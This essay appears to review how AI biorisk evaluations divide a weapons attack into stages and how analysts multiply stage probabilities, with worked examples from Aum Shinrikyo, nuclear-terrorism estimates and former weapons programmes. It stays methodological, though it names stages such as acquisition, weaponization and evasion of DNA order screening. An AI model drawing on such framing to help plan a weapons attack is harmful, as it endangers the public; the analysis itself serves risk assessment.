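| Biorisk chain, six steps (*The Reality of AI and Biorisk*) | 1 Intention, 2 Idea | 3 Data | – | 4 Live organism, 5 Culture and testing | – | 6 Dispersal | – |
| Biorisk chain, seven steps (*The Case for ESM3*) | Intention, idea | Design, learn | – | Build | Weaponization | Release | – |
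| Kill chain (*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*) | 1 Ideation | 3 Enhancement | 2 Acquisition | – | 4 Formulation | 5 Delivery | 6 Evasion |
| Ackerman and colleagues | 1 Weapon, 2 Target, 3 Agent | Optional part of 5 | 4 Acquisition | 5 Production | 6 Weaponization | 7 Delivery and execution | 8 Attack enhancement, 9 Operational security |

Stage two is acquisition in three of these schemes. It is design in Shanghai AI Lab's scheme, the idea in the six-step biorisk chain, and the choice of target in Ackerman and colleagues' scheme. Stage three varies even more and can mean making the agent in quantity, obtaining materials, turning an idea into biological data, making an agent more harmful, or choosing an agent.

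Schemes with similar stage names can also cover different work. The kill chain in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* keeps four of OpenAI's five stages almost unchanged but replaces magnification (making the agent in quantity) with enhancement (modifying the agent). It therefore has no stage for large-scale production, although Aum Shinrikyo had a great deal of trouble with that step.

### Intent and money

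Two of the biorisk chains start with an intention to cause harm, and the scheme by Ackerman and colleagues starts with the decision to seek a biological weapon rather than another kind. The other schemes start with "ideation" or planning, but ideation has several meanings. Walsh uses it to mean conceiving a plan to cause harm. Shanghai AI Lab uses it to mean generating knowledge, including knowledge of historical cases, and the kill chain's version also includes choosing an agent and reviewing the literature.

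These definitions affect what a test at this stage can measure. A question about the history of biological weapons measures knowledge, and a model that answers it well may have no effect on whether anyone forms a plan. Walsh's ideation step also includes work that other analysts might place in a later stage. In his worked example, a lone actor's online search for a supplier counts as ideation, even though the purchase would be acquisition.

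None of the eight schemes has a stage for raising money. Ackerman and colleagues come closest to covering a plot's resources, because their acquisition category includes recruiting people, finding premises, and obtaining material and equipment. But they told their experts to leave out tasks common to many kinds of terrorism, and fundraising is one of those. If an AI model helped a group fund its weapons programme through fraud, a test built on any of these schemes would probably miss that help. The omission matters little for a lone attacker with a small budget, but more for an organised group like Aum.

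### Is design a stage?

OpenAI's five stages and Walsh's five steps suit an attacker who uses an existing agent unchanged and so has nothing to design, but they have no obvious place for help from a biological design tool. Shanghai AI Lab puts design second, before the attacker has obtained anything, while the kill chain puts enhancement third, after acquisition. Ackerman and colleagues treat modification as an optional part of production.

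The optional version is the most flexible, because it fits both kinds of attacker. The kill chain's compulsory enhancement stage doesn't fit one of the two main scenarios in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, in which a novice works with a known agent and a protocol from the literature and has no need to enhance anything. Giving the stage a low chance of success would make that novice look less dangerous than the scenario implies, so an analyst would have to set the chance to 100% or remove the stage.

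The seven-step biorisk chain has a different problem. Its design, build and learn steps resemble the cycle in which biological engineers design something, build it, test it, learn from the result and start again. Presenting that cycle as a line of steps makes one round of work look like steady progress towards a weapon.

How the paper divides the steps also affects its main result. The paper judges that ESM3, an AI model for designing proteins, could make four of the seven steps (design, learn, build and weaponization) easier. It also acknowledges that its chain combines obtaining materials, getting access to a laboratory and avoiding detection into a single step, though all three remain serious obstacles. If the chain had merged design with learning and given each of these obstacles its own step, ESM3 would have helped with a smaller share of the steps. The ratings are judgements based on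 ESM3's documentation and were not tested by experiment.

The six-step version describes someone who builds an organism from its genetic sequence, moving from an idea through data to a live organism. A person who already has a live sample starts partway through the steps.

### Where secrecy belongs

Ackerman and colleagues list operational security (keeping a plot hidden) as their ninth category but say that it spans all the others. It contains 13 of their 117 tasks. The OpenAI and Walsh schemes have no stage for it.

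The sixth and last stage of the kill chain is evasion, which covers avoiding DNA order screening, disease surveillance and attempts to trace the attacker. But suppliers screen orders earlier, during acquisition, and the paper also lists screening as a barrier to that stage. An analyst who assumed a 50% chance of passing a check and counted it at both stages would wrongly put the chance at 25%.

Shanghai AI Lab avoids the problem by including export controls and checks on orders under acquisition. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan that takes a similar approach. Gray Swan gave an AI model scenarios in which an attacker was stuck on a particular step, and sorted the scenarios under 16 labels. One label joins procurement with evasion of supply-chain checks, and another joins weaponization with delivery. The test can show where safeguards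 fail, because it measures whether a model gives operational help, but it doesn't measure how much better an attacker would do with the model than without it.

Putting evasion under acquisition covers getting around checks on purchases, but not hiding laboratory work or the movement of an agent. A category that spans the whole plot describes secrecy better, but its score does not show which part of the plot the AI helped to hide.

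### When is the attack over?

OpenAI's chain ends with release, as do all three biorisk chains. By that standard, Aum completed the chain with its harmless botulinum spraying.

Walsh keeps consequences out of the chain. He estimates the probability of completing every step, then multiplies it by a separate estimate of the harm. He warns that the two are not independent. A more harmful agent may be harder to obtain, which lowers the chance of success. It may also cause more severe disease, which raises the harm, but severe or unusual disease may bring a stronger public health response, which reduces the harm. Vaccines, people's behaviour and the weather can also change the outcome after the attacker has finished.

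Shanghai AI Lab adds a sixth stage, amplification, in which the attacker uses social engineering to increase the attack's impact. Ackerman and colleagues have a similar category, attack enhancement, with five tasks. Both cover the attacker's actions but not the response of doctors and governments. Unlike the earlier stages, amplification is not necessary for an attack to kill people, so an analyst who treated it as necessary would underestimate the risk.

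*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) has the longest pathway. It starts when a developer builds and releases an AI model, before there is an attacker, and continues past the release of the biological agent to injury and death. Chin wanted to show where anyone could intervene, from limiting the model's abilities to reducing the severity of a pandemic. Chin also co-wrote the ESM3 paper, whose chain starts with an attacker's intention and stops at release. That paper examines which steps a tool makes easier, so it doesn't need the earlier and later stages.

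### Does a chemical plot fit?

Walsh's five steps fit a chemical plot with little change, and GAO's similar chain already covered both chemical and biological weapons. The six-step biorisk chain doesn't fit, because a chemical agent has no genome and never becomes a live organism. The kill chain describes enhancement as altering an organism's biology, and Ackerman and colleagues limited their scheme to bacteria.

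Several AI reports group biological and chemical weapons together. OpenAI has a single risk category for both, but its five stages describe the creation of biological threats, and the model card's five tests in that category all concern biology. Shanghai AI Lab does test chemical knowledge, but the only chain of stages it sets out is biological. A reader could therefore take a result about biology as reassurance about nerve agents, which is close to the gap that Hersman and Nelson complained about.

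Adapting the scheme to chemical weapons would require more than relabeling the stages, because the bottlenecks differ and some pathways skip a stage. Writing separate scenarios for each kind of weapon, as Gupta and colleagues did, takes more work but avoids forcing every kind into the same sequence.

### A hierarchy in place of a chain

Ackerman and colleagues' Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework differs most from the short chain. It has five levels, starting with categories, which are broad areas of activity such as production. Each category contains elements, and each element contains tasks. Each task has queries, which are questions an attacker might need to answer, and each query has prompts, the exact words someone would type into an AI model. For example, one task is to identify weapons that suit a group's aims and abilities, and one of its queries is which weapons terrorist groups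 have favoured in the past.

Ten biosecurity specialists, whose backgrounds included the FBI, US intelligence and academic medicine, reviewed a draft of the scheme and then listed the tasks. The team asked them for tasks that would stay relevant for at least five years, whatever new technology appeared. For each task, the specialists recorded whether it was technical, operational or both, and guessed how much AI could help, from not at all to extensively.

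Seven specialists and eight people with little or no technical background in biology then wrote 2,991 queries. At least three people, one of them a specialist, worked on each task, and five worked on each task where AI might help extensively. The team removed queries that someone could easily answer without AI, merged duplicates and set aside questions about terrorism in general, leaving 1,361.

*Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II* (Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues, 2025), the second paper in the series, turns this structure into a test. The team gathered more than 7,000 candidate prompts from online sources, people playing attackers and existing benchmarks. They kept 1,010 after removing duplicates and checking whether a good answer would give an attacker uplift. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III*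 (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) covers the use of the finished set.

The scheme covers early decisions in much more detail than the short chains do. Its first three categories cover the choice of weapon, target and agent and contain 30 of the 117 tasks and 405 of the 1,361 queries. OpenAI's chain puts all these choices in one stage, ideation. A single ideation score would not show whether a model had become much better at helping someone choose a target but barely better at helping them choose an agent.

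The test's link to an attacker's ability comes mainly from the people who wrote the questions. Ackerman and colleagues included non-specialists because a small extremist cell would ask more basic questions than a state's scientists. This is a sensible way to widen the test, but the non-specialists were graduate students or people with similar training, several of them in terrorism studies, and they may think more systematically than a real novice. The team acknowledges that, as far as it knows, nobody involved has planned or carried out a biological attack.

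Grouping questions also affects how models compare. Ackerman and colleagues imagine two models that answer 40 and 50 of 100 questions correctly, so the second seems more dangerous. They then sort the questions into ten groups of ten, each measuring a different aspect of risk, such as accuracy or potential damage. The first model gets four questions right in every group. The second gets every question right in five groups and none in the other five, which include potential damage and uplift, so it is no longer clear which model is the greater risk.

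The framework covers only bacteria, and it leaves out chatbots connected to automated laboratories and specialised AI models that design proteins or viruses. Ackerman and colleagues accept that an AI model also helps an attacker if it finds public information much faster than a person could, but the benchmark filters out easily answered questions, so it cannot measure the time saved. They recommend combining it with tests in which people play the attacker.

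### One failed experiment, many stages

Troubleshooting a failed experiment, such as a yeast culture that won't grow, is part of ordinary laboratory work. Almost every report on AI and biological weapons tests whether AI can help with troubleshooting, because a novice attacker would need it too, but the reports place it in different stages.

Shanghai AI Lab's list of stages puts troubleshooting under design, the second stage. But a few paragraphs later, the lab calls the same ability particularly critical in the build phase, the fourth stage.

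OpenAI's model card describes a multiple-choice test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, with questions on all five stages. It also describes three other troubleshooting tests but doesn't assign them to stages. One has 108 questions about errors in commonly published laboratory protocols. Another, TroubleshootingBench, has three questions on each of 52 protocols that scientists had used themselves and that are not available online. The third, from the research group SecureBio, has 350 questions on virology.

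*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* assigns the questions on published protocols to stages one to three, TroubleshootingBench to stages three and four, and SecureBio's virology test to stage three only. This has some logic, because the questions on published protocols rely more on written information and TroubleshootingBench more on practical experience. But all three test the ability to explain or fix a failed experiment, and someone might need that ability while growing an unmodified organism, which isn't enhancement.

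The remaining schemes would put the student's question at different stages again. Batalis would class it as planning, even if the student asked it at a laboratory bench. In the seven-step biorisk chain, it would probably belong to the learn step, because the ESM3 paper lists insight into why a stage succeeded or failed among the benefits an attacker could gain. Ackerman and colleagues include testing and verification under both acquisition and production, so the stage would depend on what the student was trying to do.

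The way a company sorts test questions into stages can distort its results. Suppose a new AI model scores 20 points higher than the last one on troubleshooting questions and no better on anything else. One company puts all its troubleshooting questions in the build stage, where they make up half the total, so it reports a rise of 10 points at that stage and none elsewhere. Another company spreads them evenly across five stages, where they make up a tenth of each, and reports a rise of 2 points at every stage. The same model appears to show a sharp increase in danger at a bottleneck in the first company's results, but only a slight general improvement in the second's.

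Reports can also differ over who benefits. Shanghai AI Lab cites experts who expect troubleshooting help to give significant uplift to novices, highly skilled individuals and groups with tens of researchers, but only moderate uplift to groups with hundreds. These are hypotheses rather than measurements, but a finding about troubleshooting in the build stage is still incomplete if it doesn't specify who was building.

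For these reasons, the specific task is a better basis for comparison than the stage. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes controlled studies as measuring how much AI changes people's ability to perform a particular task. If two reports state the task, the skill of the people and the tools available to the comparison group, a reader can compare them even when their stages have different names. Ackerman and colleagues' hierarchy would make this easier, because every prompt belongs to a task and an analyst could regroup the tasks under OpenAI's five stages or Shanghai AI Lab's six. But only vetted users can see the full task list, so most outside readers could not check the regrouping.

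## What follows from multiplying stage probabilities?

Multiplying the chances of success at each stage gives the chance that an actor completes them all. The result can change by a factor of thousands depending on how finely the analyst divides the process into stages and how they estimate the chance of success at each one. For nuclear terrorism, one author calculated a 29% chance of an attack within ten years, while another counted twenty hurdles and concluded that a terrorist bomb was close to impossible.

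### The product rule

Suppose 1,000 groups set out to make a weapon. At the first stage 500 succeed, and 400 of those also succeed at the second. The chance of completing both is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. The 0.8 is a conditional probability, because it describes only the groups that passed the first stage. If an analyst tested all 1,000 groups on the second stage and found that 450 could complete it, multiplying 0.5 by 0.45 would give 0.225 instead of 0.4, which is far too low.

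Continuing in the same way through n stages gives the product rule, which DHS used for each scenario in its event tree. S stands for success at a stage, and the bar means "given":

P(S₁ and S₂ and … and Sₙ) = P(S₁) × P(S₂ | S₁) × … × P(Sₙ | S₁, …, Sₙ₋₁)

Multiplying the stage probabilities gives the exact probability of overall success if each one is conditional on success in all earlier stages. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* applies this rule to cyber attacks to try to set a numerical threshold for AI. It calls the structure an AND-gate because every required phase must succeed.

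Long chains produce small numbers quickly. Five stages with a 0.5 chance each give 0.5⁵ = 0.031, or about one in 32.

The rule also shows where help makes the most difference, because the overall chance of success changes by the same factor as the chance of the stage that improves. Suppose five stages have chances of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.00405. If AI made the first stage certain, the overall chance would rise by only 11%, to 0.0045. If AI instead raised one of the two bottlenecks from 0.1 to 0.3, the overall chance would triple, and making that stage certain would increase it tenfold.

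Small gains at many stages also compound. If the probability of success at each of five stages rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the overall probability rises from 0.031 to 0.078, about two and a half times as high. A company that tested each stage separately might consider each gain minor.

### Alternative routes

An OR-gate requires only one of several routes to work. To find the chance that at least one does, multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from one:

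P(at least one route works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If a stage can be completed by any of three independent routes, each with a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. In the cyber model, an intruder can get into a network through a deceptive email or a software flaw, so the model combines those two chances this way before multiplying by the probabilities of the later phases.

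Closing one of the three routes only cuts the chance of success from 0.49 to 0.36. An analyst who models only one route will therefore overrate any defence that blocks it.

The figure of 0.49 is also correct only if failing on one route doesn't make an actor more likely to fail on the next. If all three routes depend on the same skill, an actor without it fails on all of them, and the chance of success could be as low as 0.2.

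### Why averages mislead

Success at different stages tends to go together because the same people attempt them. A group with money, patience and good scientists has an advantage at every stage.

Suppose half of all actors have a 0.9 chance at every stage and the other half have a 0.1 chance. The average is 0.5 per stage, so a naive calculation for five stages again gives 0.031. The correct figure is the average of the two groups' chances of finishing:

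(0.9⁵ + 0.1⁵) / 2 = 0.295

The product rule still works here if each factor is conditional on passing the earlier stages. Nine in ten of the actors who pass the first stage are able ones, so the chance of passing the second is 0.82, not 0.5. The chance rises to 0.89 at the third stage and levels off just below 0.9. Multiplying these conditional chances gives 0.295, over nine times the naive figure.

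Test data rarely provide the conditional probabilities that the multiplication rule needs. Researchers usually test people on separate tasks and report an average for each. The people who attempt a production task in a study have not all succeeded at acquisition, so their average score is not the probability of succeeding at production given success at acquisition. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* acknowledges a related gap in its cyber model, which ignores correlation between phases and uses the same probabilities for every level of attacker.

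Multiplying average probabilities can exaggerate uplift as well as understate risk. Suppose AI raises the weaker half's chance of success from 0.1 to 0.5 at every stage and does nothing for the abler half. The average rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and multiplying the averages makes the risk appear to grow more than fivefold. The true chance rises only from 0.295 to 0.311, or about 5%, because the abler half already accounted for almost every success.

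This assumes there are as many able actors as weak ones. With 1,000 weak actors for every able one, the same help would multiply the expected number of successes by more than 50.

Success at different stages can also be negatively correlated. A larger group may have more skills but also more people who might talk, so the groups most likely to succeed at production may be the least likely to stay hidden. Multiplying the average probabilities for each stage would then overstate the chance of finishing.

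### Trying again

Repeated attempts raise the chance of success even when the chain is long. If each of five stages has a 0.5 chance of success, the chance that at least one attempt passes all five exceeds one half after 22 independent attempts.

The chance of success depends heavily on how much the actor must repeat after a failure. If each of five stages has a 50% chance of success, three attempts at the entire chain give a 9% chance of finishing. But if the actor can try each stage up to three times, the chance of passing each stage is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, and the chance of finishing is 0.875⁵, or 51%. Most real work is closer to the second case, since someone who spoils a batch doesn't have to choose a target again.

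Attempts also bring exposure. Suppose an actor can repeat the whole chain without limit, but each failure carries a 10% chance of arrest. If p is the 0.031 chance per attempt, the chance of ever succeeding is then

p / (1 − (1 − p)(1 − 0.1)) = 24%

instead of certainty. A modest chance of detection can therefore matter more than another technical hurdle when the opponent is persistent.

Yearly risks accumulate like repeated attempts. A 2018 article from NDU Press uses this to explain why the investor Warren Buffett considered nuclear terrorism virtually inevitable, since a 10% chance each year gives a 99.5% chance over 50 years. The calculation assumes that the yearly chance is known and stays at 10%. If the true yearly chance is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1%, the 50-year figure is 52%, whereas using the average of about 5% a year would give 93%. Treating an uncertain risk as a known average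 overstates the chance that something happens at least once, although it understates the chance of passing every stage.

### Many weak actors or a few powerful ones?

Sandberg and Nelson's *Who Should We Fear More* (2020) represents differences between actors by giving each a level of "power". It assumes that the chance of success at a step follows a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that is close to zero for weak actors, then rises and levels off near one. It also assumes that power follows a power law, so weak actors are common and powerful ones very rare.

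If N(x) is the number of actors with power x, and s(x) their chance at each step, the expected number of successes from that level of power over n equal steps is

N(x) × s(x)ⁿ

Powerful actors have greater ability, s(x), but there are far fewer of them, N(x). The more steps there are, the more ability matters relative to the number of actors. The table uses invented figures and assumes that every actor makes one attempt.

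| Actors | Number | Chance per step | Successes, 2 steps | Successes, 5 steps | Successes, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10,000 | 0.1 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.000001 |
| Middling | 100 | 0.5 | 25 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| Powerful | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

With ten steps, the single powerful actor accounts for nearly four fifths of the expected successes. With two steps, weak actors do.

Sandberg and Nelson reach the same result. In their model, a powerful actor would be the likely perpetrator of a biological event, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of necessary steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely perpetrators. In the table, a technology that made three of five steps trivial, leaving two, would raise weak actors' share of successes from 3% to 79%.

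In this model, when the steps are unequal, the hardest step limits an actor most, as is usual for a bottleneck. Sandberg and Nelson conclude that defenders should keep the steps difficult enough and hard to bypass.

Ranking actors on a single scale of power is a large simplification. Aum Shinrikyo would rank high because it was rich and had trained scientists, yet its leading biologist had the wrong specialism. Another simplification is that every actor in the table tries to attack. If only one weak actor in 10,000 wanted to attack, there would be only one weak attacker, and the powerful actor's intentions would matter far more than the number of steps.

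### One step far harder than the rest

Sandberg and Nelson noted that their conclusion about who poses the greatest threat might not hold if one step were much harder than the others. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that such a step exists. He describes the earlier paper as attributing most of the danger to the large number of weak actors. In their abstract, Sandberg and Nelson make that claim only for short chains, so Montague is disagreeing with the view that biotechnology has already made the chain short.

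Montague thinks the hard step is finding out whether a newly designed organism would spread in the real world. He argues that spread depends mostly on the hosts and their surroundings, so a designer cannot calculate it from the organism alone, and laboratory conditions leave out most of what matters. Each redesign also needs another test. He estimates that this step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones, and thinks better AI would not help much because designers would still lack the necessary data about the world.

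On this view, only a deliberate, well-funded programme could produce a new agent capable of global harm. Montague thinks states mostly have easier ways to fight, so he considers organised groups of roughly Aum's size the most relevant threat. He advises governments to focus less on controlling access to biotechnology and more on gathering intelligence about large programmes.

The advice depends on his estimate of the difficulty, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. A very hard step keeps the total probability low, but changes at other steps still multiply it. If four earlier steps each went from a 0.1 chance to certainty, the total would rise 10,000-fold whatever the chance at the last step. The total would still be negligible if that last chance were one in 100 million, but not if it were one in 1,000, and controls on the earlier steps would then be useful.

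The argument also applies only to new agents, because an actor who uses a known one does not need the step. Montague replies that doctors and governments would also know the agent and could respond sooner. That is a reason to expect less harm than from a new agent, but an attack much smaller than a global catastrophe can still kill many people.

### Twenty hurdles to a terrorist bomb

Nuclear terrorism makes a good test case because authors have used stage probabilities to reach very different conclusions about the same kind of attack.

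In *Atomic Obsession*, Mueller (2010) lists 20 tasks that a group would have to complete in the scenario he considers most likely, a bomb made from stolen highly enriched uranium. He argues that each task may be possible, but that the chance of completing all of them is "vanishingly small". He objects to writers who consider each obstacle separately, decide that overcoming it is "not impossible", and give the impression that the whole plot is plausible.

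The arithmetic supports him if the odds at each hurdle are anywhere near even. With a 50% chance of clearing each of 20 hurdles, the chance of clearing them all is one in 1,048,576. With a one-third chance at each, it is about one in 3.5 billion.

But these hurdles are not independent, because more than half of them depend wholly or partly on accomplices staying loyal or outsiders noticing nothing. A group that has kept its secret through ten stages has shown that it is good at keeping secrets, or that nobody is looking. Suppose twelve of the hurdles depended only on whether the group can keep a secret, with even odds. That would leave nine independent hurdles, and the chance of clearing them all would be one in 512. This assumption is extreme in the other direction, but it raises the probability by a factor of about 2,000.

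The number of hurdles also depends partly on how the analyst divides up the plot. Mueller points out that he could have divided several of his hurdles further. With 30 hurdles at even odds, the overall chance of success would fall to about one in a billion, although the plot would be no harder.

### Bunn's three stages

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) uses far fewer stages and includes alternative routes and repeated attempts. Bunn offers his numbers as one plausible set and invites readers to substitute their own. He assumes two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of making a serious attempt to obtain a nuclear weapon or nuclear material, for an average of 0.6 attempts per year. Each attempt uses one of four routes.

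| Route | Chance the group chooses it | Chance it works | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Theft with inside help | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| Black market | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Supply by a state | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.20. Bunn adds them because a group chooses one route per attempt and does not try all four. He then multiplies by a 0.4 chance that the group can turn what it has into a working bomb and a 0.7 chance that it delivers and detonates it:

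0.20 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.056 per attempt

1 − (1 − 0.056)^0.6 = 0.034 per year

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ = 0.29 over ten years

At an assumed cost of $4 trillion per attack, the expected loss is $1.17 trillion per decade.

The result is sensitive to the inputs. Halving the chance of success on every route and the chance of making a working bomb cuts the ten-year probability from 29% to 8%. Bunn knew of three to six attempts in the previous fifteen years, which suggests that each group has a 10 to 20% chance of making an attempt in a given year. He used 30% to allow for undetected attempts. Using 15% instead would lower the ten-year probability to 16%.

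Errors are also easy to miss in a chain of multiplications, as one of Bunn's own calculations shows. He considers a counterterrorism policy that removes 20% of the groups and cuts the others' chance of success by 40%, and reports that the ten-year risk falls by a factor of three, to 9.4%. But his calculation starts from a 0.034 chance of success per attempt, while his own parameters give 0.056. With the correct figure, the policy roughly halves the risk, to about 15%.

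Fixed odds for each route also leave out an opponent's ability to adapt, as they did in the DHS event tree. If guards made theft with inside help impossible and nothing else changed, the 0.20 would fall to 0.11. If the groups that preferred that route went to the black market instead, it would fall only to 0.17. Bunn expects groups to choose whichever method looks most likely to work, but his example holds their choices constant.

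### What separates the two estimates

Bunn's probability of 0.056 per attempt is almost 60,000 times the probability of clearing 20 hurdles at even odds. Yet an average chance of only 87% at each of the 20 hurdles would produce his figure. Few people could say with confidence whether a competent group's chance of keeping a smuggler loyal is 50% or 87%, so a long list of hurdles magnifies a difference that nobody can measure. Bunn cites work finding that the choice of model structure typically adds far more uncertainty than the values put into the model.

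Michael Levi, another writer on nuclear terrorism, takes a position between the two. According to Mueller, Levi lists many of the same difficulties, warns against worst-case thinking and proposes a "Murphy's Law of Nuclear Terrorism", which holds that whatever can go wrong for the terrorists might. He also makes the argument behind the cyber kill chain, that the defence needs to succeed only once. But he treats an attack as a real possibility and asks how far good defences can tilt the odds. By the product rule, six independent defences that each stop 25% of the plots they face would together stop 82%, so none of them has to be close to perfect. Mueller objects that speaking of merely tilting the odds understates how heavily they already favour the defence.

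A 2007 post on Arms Control Wonk, a specialist blog, called Bunn's calculation plausible but put the probability about ten times lower because nuclear material is hard to get. Even at that lower probability, the expected loss at Bunn's assumed cost would be over $100 billion per decade, enough to justify a large security programme. At one in a million per attempt, roughly the result of multiplying 20 even odds, it would be about $23 million. The dispute therefore hardly affects policy if the true probability is anywhere near Bunn's, but it matters a great deal if the probability is near one in a million.

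History has not settled the question. No terrorist nuclear attack has occurred in the twenty years since Bunn's article. His figures, held constant, gave about a 50% chance of no attack over that period, while a risk estimate near zero, like Mueller's, gave almost 100%. The record therefore favours Mueller, but only by two to one, and governments improved the security of nuclear material during the period, which would have lowered the risk in Bunn's model too.

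A Harvard Belfer Center reply to sceptics separates Mueller's case into three claims: that people exaggerate terrorists' nuclear intent and capability, that success is extremely unlikely, and that fear of nuclear terrorism has produced harmful policies. Only the claim about success depends on combining the odds of clearing each hurdle. If hardly any group wants a bomb, the risk is low even if Bunn is right about the odds that an attempt succeeds.

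### The multiple-stage fallacy and its opposite

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and reasoning, calls the general error the multiple-stage fallacy. An author lists several stages that supposedly all have to happen, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them into a very low total. His example is an August 2015 article in which the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver put Trump's chance at 2%, which is what six stages at roughly even odds would give, but Trump won the nomination.

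One surprise doesn't prove that an estimate was wrong, since things with a 2% chance do happen. Yudkowsky objects to the method. The blog post *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes what he considers the method's most important flaw, a failure to multiply conditional probabilities. To estimate Trump's chance at a late stage, a forecaster has to imagine a world in which Trump has already survived all the earlier stages, and ask what else would have to be true of that world. Silver was probably using the view of Trump he held before any of those stages had happened.

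Authors can also leave out alternative routes, treat a helpful step as necessary, or be too reluctant to use high probabilities. *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, notes that by late March 2016 prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That implied something like an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and a 90% chance of getting through the convention if he did. An author who avoids such numbers because they look overconfident can make almost anything seem unlikely by adding stages.

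These objections all apply to Mueller's argument to some degree. His list covers one scenario, many of the hurdles depend on the same quality, and his conclusion depends on the odds at each being well short of certain. But the objections don't show that he is wrong. The product rule is valid, and the fallacy lies in how people choose the numbers. If all 20 tasks are necessary and a real group would have a 50% chance at each after completing the ones before, its chance of completing them all is about one in a million.

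Ignoring the need to succeed at every stage is just as serious a mistake. Psychologists have long found that people can judge a detailed story more likely than one of its parts, though it can't be, and a vivid account of a plot invites this error. Someone who sees an AI model give good answers about every stage of a weapons pathway may overestimate a novice's chance of completing it. Even a 70% chance of success at each of eight stages leaves less than a 6% chance of completing them all.

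Adding alternative routes can inflate the total probability, just as adding stages shrinks it. Ten ways to attack, each with a 5% chance of working, give a 40% chance that at least one works, if they are independent and someone tries them all. An author who keeps thinking of new routes and gives each a few per cent, because a lower figure would feel overconfident, can make almost any outcome seem likely.

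A simple check catches some of these errors. Dividing a stage in two should leave the overall probability unchanged, so if a stage has a 50% chance of success, two equally likely halves must have about 71% each. An analyst can ask one group of experts about the whole stage and another about the halves. If both groups answer "about even" to every question, the overall estimate depends on how many stages the analyst chose.

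## Are the stages really sequential and separable?

In real weapons programmes, the stages are only partly sequential and separable. Work on one stage often starts before another has finished, a late failure can force people to revisit an early choice, and the choice of agent changes what production and delivery require. An analyst who adds up the time for each stage, or scores each stage by itself, can therefore be badly wrong even if every figure is reasonable.

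Much of the evidence comes from scholars who interviewed people from old weapons programmes. They concluded that lists of materials and equipment leave out how teams learn, share skills and take orders.

### Loops and overlaps

The wartime American atomic bomb project ran design and production side by side. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* examines how much of that work depended on skill nobody had written down (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995; reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, 1996). It also shows how a production result can overturn a design.

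Designers at Los Alamos planned a plutonium weapon when they had only tiny laboratory samples of plutonium. In the spring of 1944, they found that plutonium from the new production reactors behaved differently, and in July they abandoned the design. They had to find another way to use the material or write off the huge investment in making it. A model that simply puts design before production leaves out this effect of production on design. The money already spent on production also limited what the designers could choose next.

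Overlapping the stages was still a sensible risk for a project short of time. Waiting for reactor material would have avoided the work on the abandoned weapon but delayed everything else. The project also had a separate uranium design, which the discovery did not affect. A small group would rarely have the resources to pursue a second line of work as a backup.

Biological programmes went back to earlier stages too. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, interviewed former American and Soviet bioweapons scientists. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls them saying that the biggest problems began when they started making the agent, and that they then had to return to the drawing board.

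Even a simple loop changes a schedule a great deal. Suppose a programme has three stages of six months each, and a test at the end has a 60% chance of sending the team back to the start. A chain without loops gives 18 months. If r is the chance of going back, the expected time is

18 / (1 − r) = 18 / 0.4 = 45 months

If the team only has to repeat the last two stages, the expected time is 6 + 12/0.4 = 36 months. A team that learns from each failure will finish sooner on average, while one that misreads the cause could repeat those stages indefinitely.

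### What the choice of agent fixes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told Hear This Idea that skill with one biological agent transfers poorly to another, even within the same family of organisms. Groups that fail with one agent often switch to another, hoping it will be easier, and then have to start learning again. Aum Shinrikyo's move to chemical weapons is a partial exception, because the cult already had a trained chemist.

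Civilian scientists also need time to adapt. The Soviet facility Vector, created in the 1970s, recruited leading virologists and had weapons scientists from another site to train them, but its staff still spent about five years learning weapons work. American scientists, who had no earlier programme to learn from, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough about their agents.

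Scoring acquisition and production separately can hide this dependence on the agent. Suppose agent X is easy to obtain (a 0.8 chance) but hard to produce (0.1), and agent Y is the reverse. The chance of completing both stages is 0.08 for either agent. An analyst who averages the two agents at each stage gets 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20. One who takes the higher chance at each stage gets 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, though neither agent is easy at both stages. The DHS event tree avoided this particular error by analysing one agent at a time.

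Whether a program succeeds also depends on how the weapon is meant to be used. According to a review of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016, *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*), the United States spent almost three decades building a complete capability for research, production and testing, but never produced a biological weapon that suited its military doctrine. An assessor checking the stages one by one could have marked most of them complete.

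### Skill that belongs to a team

MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed nearly fifty current or retired members of nuclear weapons laboratories, including designers and computing experts. The designers said that theory, computer models and test results left gaps, which they filled with what they called "judgment". A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of the craft but gave up.

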